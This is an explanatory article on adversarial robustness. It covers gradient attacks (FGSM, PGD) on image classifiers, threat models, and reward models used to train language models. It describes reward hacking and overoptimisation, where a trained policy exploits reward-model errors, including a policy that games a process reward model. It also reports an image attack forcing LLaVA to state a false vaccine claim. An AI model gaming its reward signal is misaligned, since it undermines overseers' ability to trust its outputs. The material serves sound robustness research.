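# Adversarial robustness of classifiers and reward models under optimisation pressure

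## Classifiers, reward models and optimisation

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model still gives correct outputs when someone searches for inputs that make it fail. The best-known failures are in image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can make the model mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. Robustness also matters for reward models, the learned scorers that developers use in place of human judgement to train language models such as ChatGPT. Training pushes the language model towards outputs that score highly, whether or not a person would agree with the scores.

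### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and computes a score for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the scores for a photograph are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox", the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the label is "cat".

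Training requires a measure of how wrong an output is, called a loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.42 if the photograph shows a cat and 1.42 if it shows a dog. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which are the network's adjustable parameters. The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The algorithm moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many labelled examples.

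The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie, and an input that crosses it changes label. Accuracy on a test set measures how many inputs lie on the right side of the boundary, but not how close each one is to it.

An attacker can hold the weights fixed and take the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows the direction of change that increases the loss for each pixel. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used optimisation to look for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier output a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixel values in their permitted range. For every network and image they tried, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original. They called such inputs adversarial examples. Random noise was far less effective. On MNIST, a standard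 set of small handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Logistic regression, for example, computes a weighted sum of the pixels and converts it into a probability. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If every weight has a size of 0.02 (a figure chosen for illustration), moving each pixel by 0.25 against the sign of its weight lowers the sum by 0.25 × 0.02 × 784 = 3.92. This would lower a sum of 2 to −1.92, and the probability from 0.88 to 0.13. Moving each pixel by the same amount in a random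 direction typically shifts the sum by only 0.14, because most of the changes cancel. The paper uses this effect in a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. A logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% after a step of 0.25. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs still labelled correctly after the strongest allowed attack, measures this kind of weakness.

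### Reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers usually make one by adding a small output layer to a language model (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). They train it on comparisons because people find it hard to give consistent absolute scores. For each prompt, a person reads two responses and picks one, which is labelled "chosen"; the other is labelled "rejected".

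To turn choices into scores, developers borrow the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a person picks the first response over the second at σ(R(first) − R(second)), where R is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for one comparison is then

loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)).

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" The chosen response attributes the colour to the scattering of sunlight and scores 1.2, while the rejected one attributes it to reflections from the sea and scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives the person's choice a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The gradient would also be more than twice as steep, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly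 have the most influence on training. Once the chosen response is ahead by 5 points, the loss is below 0.01 and the pair has almost no further influence.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The loss also doesn't directly constrain the score of a response unlike any in the comparisons. That score depends on how the network extrapolates.

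A reward model is thus closely related to a classifier. The Bradley–Terry loss is the cross-entropy loss of a two-class classifier that predicts which of two responses a person picked, and accuracy on new pairs corresponds to accuracy on a test set. A classifier's score can also serve as a reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews and rewarded a language model for text that the classifier rated as positive.

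However, the labels are noisier than labels such as "cat" or "dog". When the researchers on that project each picked the best of four text samples, they agreed about 60% of the time, while random guessing would give 25%. Many developers now reduce human labelling by using an LLM judge, a language model that grades responses and can write out its reasoning first.

### Policies and how to optimise them

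A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A language model is a policy: it gives a probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one), and the product of these is the probability of the whole response. For a small example, imagine a policy with only three possible responses to a question in arithmetic:

- a bare correct answer, with probability 0.5 and a reward-model score of 0;
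- a correct answer with an explanation, with probability 0.4 and a score of 1;
- a long, confident explanation that ends in a wrong answer, with probability 0.1 and a score of 3.

The third score is an error of the reward model. The average score is 0.7, and 90% of the responses are correct.

Reinforcement learning samples responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the policy's weights to make responses with above-average scores more probable. It then samples again from the updated policy. In the example, the wrong answer becomes more probable and the bare answer less probable, regardless of why the wrong answer has a score of 3. Training also uses far more reward model scores than human judgments. Ziegler and his co-authors scored two million sampled responses in a training run, using reward models that for some tasks were trained on only 5,000 human comparisons.

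Best-of-n sampling gets higher scores without training the policy. It draws n responses from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study that applied the procedure to summaries, describes the result as "a mildly optimized policy". In the arithmetic example, the wrong answer is selected whenever it appears among the samples, which happens 10% of the time with one sample, 34% with four, 81% with sixteen and 99.9% with sixty-four.

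Both methods move the distribution of responses away from where it started, and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far. For each response, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms with the new probabilities as weights:

KL(new, old) = Σ new(y) × log(new(y) / old(y)).

Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If training moves the three probabilities from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the divergence is 1.06 nats. Swapping the old and new distributions changes it to 0.89 nats. In the order used here, the divergence is most sensitive to probability that the new policy puts on responses the old one almost never gave.

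Developers commonly train the policy to maximise the average score minus β times its KL divergence from the starting policy, where β is a number they choose. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in practice, the reward model's score usually arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty applies to each token. The penalty for a token is β times the difference between the log-probabilities that the two policies give it. Ziegler and his co-authors used the penalty partly to keep the policy within the range of text where the reward model was valid. They noted that without it, optimising their sentiment classifier's score would lead to incoherent text.

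Lambert derives the best possible policy under this goal, which multiplies each starting probability by e^(score/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For the arithmetic example, this rule gives the following.

| | Bare answer | Answer with explanation | Wrong answer | Average score | Share correct | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.70 | 90% | 0 |
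| Optimum, β = 1 | 14% | 30% | 56% | 1.98 | 44% | 0.70 |
| Optimum, β = 0.25 | 0.1% or less | 0.1% | 99.9% | 3.00 | 0.1% | 2.29 |

The penalty limits the size of the move regardless of its direction. A larger β would have protected the correct answers here, but it would equally have held back an improvement if the reward model's scores had been right. The table also shows why two kinds of reward need separate names. The proxy reward is the score being optimised, here the reward model's score, and the gold reward is the judgement it is meant to stand for, here correctness. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the gold reward falls as the proxy reward rises.

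### Attacking an input and training a policy

Attacking a classifier and training against a reward model both involve searching for inputs (responses, in the reward model's case) that have a particular effect on a learned function. Either search can find errors in the function that raise the score, even if such errors are rare. This is why it makes sense to study the two together, though the similarity is limited.

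An attacker targeting a classifier usually starts from one input and may change it only within a stated limit, such as a maximum shift per pixel. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and the attack may succeed by producing a single misclassified image. Training against a reward model changes the policy, which alters its responses to every prompt at once. No limit applies to any one response, because the KL penalty restrains only the average drift from the reference policy. Training therefore tends to find a general pattern of behaviour rather than a single input, and that pattern can appear on prompts that were not used in training.

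A gradient attack also needs the weights of the model under attack, whereas reinforcement learning needs only its scores. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tried both on process reward models, which score the separate steps of a piece of reasoning. Their gradient search produced strings of tokens that no one would write, while reinforcement learning produced natural text. One scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, withstood the gradient search. Its average score for flawed solutions fell from 0.658 to 0.437 when the researchers inserted 100 optimised tokens. Yet a policy trained against the same scorer drifted towards minimal text that avoided errors by leaving out substance. This result covers one scorer and one form of gradient attack, but it shows that a model can withstand a gradient attack and still be exploited by reinforcement learning.

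The largest difference is intent. An attacker is trying to cause an error, whereas training only optimises for a higher score. The research nonprofit FAR.AI writes in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that the "adversary" in training may be no more than a fairly stupid optimisation process. FAR.AI still considers the training case especially dangerous, because when a policy earns its reward from a learned scorer, its objective directly rewards exploiting that scorer. The same objective also rewards genuine improvement. If the well-explained correct answer had been the one that scored 3, the same procedure would have made the policy better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that training usually involves both. High scores go along with real quality early on, and stronger optimisation then moves the policy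 into regions that the scorer's training data barely covered. A classifier's failure rate under attack can't be applied directly to a reward model, because an attacker keeps only the changes that cause errors, while training also keeps real improvements.

The scorer can also be updated during training. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting human comparisons while their policy trained, and found that this stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. A scorer can be under optimisation pressure even if it never supplies a training signal. FAR.AI points out that if developers use a scorer only to decide which training runs to abandon, they are still selecting for models that do well on it.

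Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used rewards learned from human choices to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Ziegler and colleagues used learned human preferences to fine-tune pretrained language models in 2019, and by the end of 2022 the method was part of ChatGPT's training.

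## Natural accuracy and robust accuracy

### Natural and adversarial risk

Natural accuracy is the share of ordinary, unmodified test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. A test set is only a sample, so the figure is an estimate. It estimates a property of the whole distribution of inputs x and correct labels y, which depends on the natural risk, or average loss:

natural risk = E[loss(f(x), y)].

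Here f is the classifier and E is the average over the distribution. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the natural risk is the error rate, and natural accuracy is one minus the error rate.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, add an attacker to this definition. They specify a set S of allowed changes to each input and replace the ordinary loss with the highest loss that any allowed change can produce:

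adversarial risk = E[max over δ in S of loss(f(x + δ), y)].

The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker can choose a different change for each input. With the 0-or-1 loss, an input counts as an error if the classifier mislabels it under at least one allowed change, and robust accuracy is one minus the resulting risk. For images, S usually contains every change that shifts each pixel value by at most a fixed amount ε, the perturbation budget. A common budget is 8/255 of the brightness range, or 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

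An adversary may leave the input unchanged, so the adversarial risk can't be lower than the natural risk. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the difference between the two the boundary error. It is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within the budget of its decision boundary.

Low natural risk does not usefully limit the boundary error. Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is always "positive". A classifier gives the right label except on fifty intervals, each 0.0002 wide, centred at 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99. The intervals cover 1% of the range, so natural accuracy is 99%. But every input is within 0.01 of an interval, so an attacker who can move each input by up to 0.01 can always cause an error. The boundary error is therefore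 99% and robust accuracy is zero. Making the intervals a hundred times narrower would raise natural accuracy to 99.99% but leave robust accuracy at zero.

This proves only that natural and robust accuracy can differ. Whether they do in trained networks has to be measured. Mądry and his co-authors trained an ordinary network on MNIST digits that classified 99.2% of test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

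The definition also assumes that no allowed change alters the correct label. Zhang and his co-authors break this assumption in their own toy example, where the correct label alternates between bands as wide as the budget. A classifier that is right everywhere then has a natural error of 0% but a robust error of 100%, because every input can be moved into a neighbouring band, where the correct label is counted as an error.

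### The linear case

A linear classifier, such as the logistic regression model described earlier, classifies an image by the sign of a weighted sum of its pixel values. This rule is simple enough that the worst allowed change to the image can be calculated exactly.

Take an image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, the format of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. That makes 3,072 values. Let every weight have a size of 0.01, with either sign, and let the budget be 8/255, or about 0.031. The change in the score is the sum of each weight times the change in its pixel value. No pixel's change restricts another's, so the attacker can choose them one by one. To lower the score as far as possible, each value moves by the full budget against the sign of its weight, and the total effect is

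0.01 × 8/255 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

Now give each of the same moves a random sign. The contributions mostly cancel, and their sum has an average of zero and a standard deviation of

0.01 × 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017.

The worst-case change shifts the score about 55 times as much as a typical change with random signs, although both move every pixel value by the same amount. For an image with a score of 0.5, the worst-case change easily reverses the label, whereas random signs would have to shift the score by 29 standard deviations to do so.

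The ratio is the square root of the number of values, so it grows with the size of the image. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, it is 388.

The same arithmetic also gives the smallest change that causes an error, which is a second way to express robustness. For the image with a score of 0.5, that change is 0.5 / (0.01 × 3,072), or a little over 4/255 per pixel value. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists the average size of this smallest change as a common alternative to fixing a budget and measuring the loss.

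### From one step to many

A neural network isn't linear, but over a short distance its loss is close to a straight-line approximation:

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to pixel value i. The sum has the same form as the linear classifier's score, with gradients in place of weights. It therefore has the same solution, which is to move every value by the full budget in the direction of its gradient's sign:

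x′ = x + ε × sign(g).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It is exact for logistic regression, where the loss depends only on a linear score. For a deep network it is an approximation, and it can fail because the gradient at the original image may point the wrong way once the pixels have changed by a few brightness steps.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. (It is called "descent" because maximising the loss is the same as minimising its negative.) The version that Mądry and his co-authors use works as follows.

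1. Start at a random point within the budget, by adding a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point.
3. Move each value by a step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set. Any value that has moved more than ε from the original returns to the nearest value within ε, and any value outside the valid brightness range returns to the edge of that range.
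5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and check the label.

Written as a formula, where Π is the projection, the update is

x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α × sign(g(x(t)))].

A pixel with an original value of 100 and a budget of 8 must stay between 92 and 108. If it starts at 103, moves in steps of 2 and its gradient stays positive, it goes to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. If the gradient's sign flips at 107, the pixel goes back to 105, a reversal that FGSM cannot make.

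In practice, the extra steps cause more errors. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and his co-authors tested a network trained on attacked inputs, a defence called adversarial training. It classified 87.3% of ordinary images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. The network and the budget were the same throughout, so the last three figures all estimate the same robust accuracy. Each is an upper bound, because another attack might succeed where these failed. The lowest figure is therefore the best estimate, and it puts the boundary error at 41.5% or more.

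Undefended networks tend to take much less effort to fool. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) tests CLIP, an OpenAI model that labels an image by comparing it with written class descriptions. The accuracy of a large version of CLIP on a group of general image datasets fell from 83.7% to 4.0% after ten steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255, a single brightness step.

The random start lets an attacker run PGD several times and keep the best result. Mądry and his co-authors ran it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients would not do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated points with a far higher loss could still exist. Later results also give reason for caution. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025) report in *Calibrating Uncertainty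 for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* that one defended version of CLIP averaged 31.6% accuracy over sixteen datasets under PGD but 17.9% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks.

Robust accuracy can rarely be computed exactly. *CalCErt* (2026), a paper on medical image classifiers, notes that the problem is coNP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently for every network. Natural accuracy is far easier to measure, since an average over a few thousand test images is usually close to the true value.

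### Random changes

Accuracy under random noise is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after a random change. The linear example shows why this can be high when robust accuracy is low. Training on noise does little to raise robust accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits after randomly adding or subtracting 0.25 at each pixel. The network mislabelled 86.2% of FGSM examples with the same budget, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise and 17.9% for one trained on FGSM examples.

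Probabilistic robustness is a similar measure, computed for each input separately. It is the probability that the label stays correct when a change is drawn at random from within the budget. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) credits the idea to a 2018 paper by Webb and colleagues. In the example with fifty intervals, a random move of up to 0.01 lands on an error about 1% of the time, so probabilistic robustness is about 99% while robust accuracy is zero.

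Real networks show nearly the same contrast. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained models on both measures. The table shows three of its CIFAR-10 networks, which have the same architecture but were trained differently. The random changes to each pixel value are uniformly distributed and no larger than 0.03.

| Training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Probabilistic robustness | Correct with and without noise |
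|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 93.3% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 83.5% |

*PRBench* averages probabilistic robustness only over inputs that the network originally labelled correctly. The last column multiplies that average by natural accuracy, which gives roughly the accuracy under noise across all inputs. This changes the ranking. The adversarially trained network has the highest probabilistic robustness but classifies the fewest noisy images correctly, because it made more mistakes before any noise was added. *PRBench* concludes that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", which is true of the conditional measure, but a user who wants fewer errors overall under mild noise would be better off with either of the other two networks.

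An average can also hide differences between inputs. If a classifier is correct on 99% of random changes overall, it might fail on 1% of the changes to every input, or on every change to 1% of inputs. *PRBench* therefore also reports the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correctly classified under at least 99% of random changes. This share is 89.8% for the ordinary network and 98.0% for the adversarially trained one.

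Probabilistic robustness depends on the distribution of the changes as well as their maximum size. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) defines it for any noise distribution that stays within the budget. With a radius of 0.1, the ordinary network in the table scores 62% under uniform noise and 44% under Gaussian noise.

*PRBench* argues that the probabilistic measure is more practical, since many applications only need the risk of failure to stay below an acceptable level. This is reasonable for sensor noise, where nobody selects the changes, but much less reassuring when the changes come from a search. If 1% of random changes to an input cause a failure, a person who tries 100 of them at random will find a failure 63% of the time, and gradients make the search far more efficient. Random testing can also miss rare failures. Carlini and his co-authors give the example of a system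 that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem.

### Natural distribution shift

A classifier may also face unaltered inputs that differ from its test set, such as photographs from another source or drawings of familiar objects. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reserves the term "natural distribution shift" for test sets made only of unmodified images, and calls adversarial examples and added noise "synthetic" shifts.

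CLIP's natural accuracy is much higher than its robust accuracy. *Robust CLIP*, a 2024 paper on defending the model, tested it on two variants of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy was 87.9% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and 59.6% on a set of sketches. With adversarial changes of at most 2/255 per pixel value, these figures fell to 0.0% and 0.1%.

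Robustness to synthetic shifts doesn't reliably carry over to natural ones either. Taori and his co-authors evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found little or no transfer in many cases. A more accurate model usually does better on a shifted test set too, so they measured how far each model exceeded the accuracy that its standard test score would predict.

Adversarially trained models did have an advantage on one kind of natural shift, small differences between neighbouring frames of a video. On one of the two video datasets, their accuracy exceeded the prediction by an average of 6.7 percentage points. They lost less accuracy from frame to frame but started from a lower level, and ResNet-50 models were still on average 8.5 points less accurate on these frames with adversarial training than without it.

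### Calibration

Calibration concerns the confidence a classifier attaches to a label, usually the highest softmax probability. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) formally defines a classifier as perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions made with confidence p, a share p is correct. If the classifier with fifty intervals of errors reports 99% confidence on every input, it is perfectly calibrated because it is right 99% of the time, but its robust accuracy is still zero.

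Calibration can also change without affecting accuracy. Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's scores by one number before the softmax. In the earlier example with "cat", "dog" and "fox", dividing the scores by 2 lowers the confidence in "cat" from 0.66 to 0.50 but leaves "cat" in first place. The method therefore has no effect on classification accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. It has no effect on robust accuracy either, because scaling leaves the predicted label unchanged at every point that an attack could reach.

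A calibrated model may not become less confident under attack, so users can't rely on its confidence to discard doubtful cases. Lu and colleagues found that attacked images often led CLIP to produce wrong labels with less uncertainty than the original images had. *CalCErt* points out that an attack can also push a classifier's confidence arbitrarily far up or down without changing its correct label, which matters in medicine if a doctor acts on the confidence.

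### Threat models

Robust accuracy depends on the threat model, which is the set of assumptions about the attacker. Carlini and his co-authors divide these into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that scored 45.8%, the attacker aimed for any wrong label, could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps, and knew all of the network's weights.

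Limiting the attacker's knowledge changes the result considerably. Mądry and his co-authors also attacked that network with images optimised against other networks, as an attacker without access to its weights might. Its accuracy was at least 64.2% when the images came from an independently trained copy with the same defence, and at least 85.6% when they came from an undefended copy. Carlini and his co-authors recommend assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a replaceable key becomes public.

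Attack goals also differ in difficulty. *Robust CLIP* includes an attack on LLaVA, a language model that uses CLIP to process images. The attack succeeded if LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as a false claim about vaccines. With 10,000 steps and a budget of 2/255, all 150 attempts on the undefended system succeeded. The attack was much less successful with 500 steps, so testing with only 500 would have made the system look safer than it was.

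The attacker's capability depends on how the threat model measures the size of a change. An ℓ∞ budget limits the largest change to any pixel value, an ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and an ℓ0 budget limits how many values change. These budgets aren't interchangeable. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, so an error caused this way wouldn't refute a claim of robustness up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.5. It could still show that the claim has little practical value. For similar reasons, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other physical systems, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models.

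Small pixel budgets are popular because they are precise, though real attackers have no reason to stay within them. Carlini and his co-authors accept that robustness within such a budget doesn't imply robustness to more realistic attacks. They still defend using these budgets, arguing that a model that fails within one will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) drops the limit on perturbation size and requires only that the image keep its meaning. One of its attacks covers the image with a semi-transparent geometric pattern. Six people who labelled such images were right more than 93% of the time at every opacity tested, while most of the models tested often lost significant accuracy at the lowest opacity. Fine-tuning on these patterns protected a network against new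 shapes but not against new colours.

Training against a reward model sets no limit on any one response, so it is closer to this threat model than to one with a pixel budget. A test that makes small edits to ordinary responses therefore covers only some of the responses the policy can produce.

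## Why accurate classifiers are fragile and what robustness costs

The classifier with fifty narrow intervals of errors is an artificial case, and it doesn't explain why networks trained on real photographs have errors close to almost every input. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ on what would fix the problem. If the problem comes from how developers train networks, better training should remove it with little loss of accuracy, but if it comes from the task itself, any training method that makes a network more robust will also make it less accurate.

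### High-dimensional geometry

In a space with many dimensions, even a tiny set of errors can be close to nearly every point. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The classifier has to identify which of two concentric spheres a point is on, where the spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii of 1 and 1.3. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then ran PGD along the surface of the inner sphere, so every point it reached was a valid input with the same correct label. The nearest errors it found were on average 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

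On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.045 when n is 500. Whichever direction one calls "up", almost the whole surface therefore lies near the equator. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere. The errors are farthest from other points if they all sit in one cap around a pole, but a cap that covers 1% of the surface begins only 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.10. The average distance to an error is then about 0.10, and no other arrangement of the errors can increase it. For any classifier, the limit is roughly

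average distance = Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Doubling the distance would mean cutting the error rate from 1% to about 1 in 600,000. The networks that Gilmer and his co-authors trained all came close to this limit.

The limit applies only to classifiers that make some errors. A network with quadratic units, which can represent a sphere exactly, learned a perfect boundary with unlimited training data. When trained on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than 300 of the 500 numbers that define its boundary had values that allow errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that produces a nearly perfect robust classifier for the two spheres from a modest amount of data. Robustness is therefore possible on this task, but it requires an error rate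 far lower than ordinary testing can measure.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied a similar argument to photographs. For a linear classifier, the error rate on noisy copies of an image determines the distance to the nearest error. If the classifier mislabels 1% of copies with a noise level of 0.1 per pixel value, the nearest error is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.23. At that noise level, a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 from the original, over twenty times as far. Neural networks roughly followed the same rule. In one ImageNet example, 0.1% of noisy copies were labelled "miniature poodle". The rule predicts an error with that label at 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack allowed to cause any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the distance predicted for one label can greatly overstate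 the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

On this account, robustness to noise and robustness to attacks should improve together. Ford and his co-authors found that both improved whether they trained on noisy images or attacked ones, but training on noise mainly helped with noise. The extra distance can also be too small to matter at a standard attack budget, as it was for the noise-trained network in *PRBench*.

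Some theorems apply even to perfect classifiers. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that if a class takes up enough of the input space and the dimension is high, nearly all its members are close to the class boundary. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested whether real images meet this condition. They scaled the same photographs to several sizes, added altered copies to have enough data, and estimated the volume of a box containing each class. For photographs of vegetable seeds with n pixel values, the average volume was about e^(−0.80n) at 32 by 32 pixels and e^(−2.91n) at 96 by 96. For classes this compact, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is negative, so the theorem does not guarantee that they have any adversarial examples.

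Across 192 networks, attacks became easier as image resolution rose from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. For a ResNet-50 behind a denoising filter, the mean squared change per pixel value needed for a 90% success rate on the seed images fell about fourfold. However, the larger images have 39 times as many values, so the total ℓ2 distance to an error roughly tripled, even though the changes became harder to see. Malekzadeh Goradel and her co-authors leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

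Geometry also can't account for all the fragility on MNIST, because a trained network's errors could have been much farther from ordinary digits without becoming rarer. Gilmer and his co-authors constructed a set that contained 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. Their trained network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but the average distance from a digit to its nearest error was only 1.3.

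Adversarial examples can lie inside the region that real data occupy. The attack on the spheres never left that region, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites evidence that the same happens with images. The paper concludes that another proposed explanation, that networks fail because attacked images lie outside the region, can't be the full explanation.

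### Predictive features that people don't use

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people can't see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that this is a major source of adversarial examples. The paper defines a feature as any number computed from the input. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if that correlation survives the worst allowed change to the input. A faint texture common in photographs of cats could be useful but not robust, since small pixel changes can add or remove it.

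They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 as follows.

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Take each training image, such as a dog, and pick a target class at random, such as "cat".
3. Change the image slightly until the network labels it "cat".
4. Store the changed image with the label "cat". To a person it is still a dog, with the wrong label.
5. Train a new network only on these images, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

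The new network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. If the changes had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have scored about 10%, the rate for guessing. The small changes must therefore contain information about what real cats look like.

The attack may also have altered visible features slightly in the direction of the target, so a second version of the experiment chose targets by a fixed rule. For example, every dog was labelled "cat". A network that learned to recognise the visible dog would then call real dogs "cat" in the final test, but the new network still scored 43.7%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the first and second versions reached 87.9% and 64.4%.

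Ilyas and his co-authors also built a training set that contained mainly robust features. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, altered an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activity in the network's last hidden layer as the training image. Ordinary training on the altered images gave a classifier with good natural accuracy and substantial robust accuracy. When they used an ordinarily trained network to alter the images instead, the resulting classifier had almost no robustness. So ordinary training can produce a fairly robust network, given the right data.

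The same account explains why an attack on one network often works on another, since networks trained on similar data learn similar features. Ilyas and his co-authors trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the easiest to fool with attacks made for the original network.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts how several research groups, some of them sceptical at first, replicated and extended the result. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five medical image datasets and again found useful non-robust features. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images that robust networks classify better than ordinary networks do, and attributes this to non-robust features that mislead the ordinary networks.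 If that is right, these features can cause mistakes even without an attacker.

But not every adversarial example uses non-robust features, so removing all of those features would still leave some adversarial examples. Ilyas and his co-authors acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images from which a new network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as a separate category.

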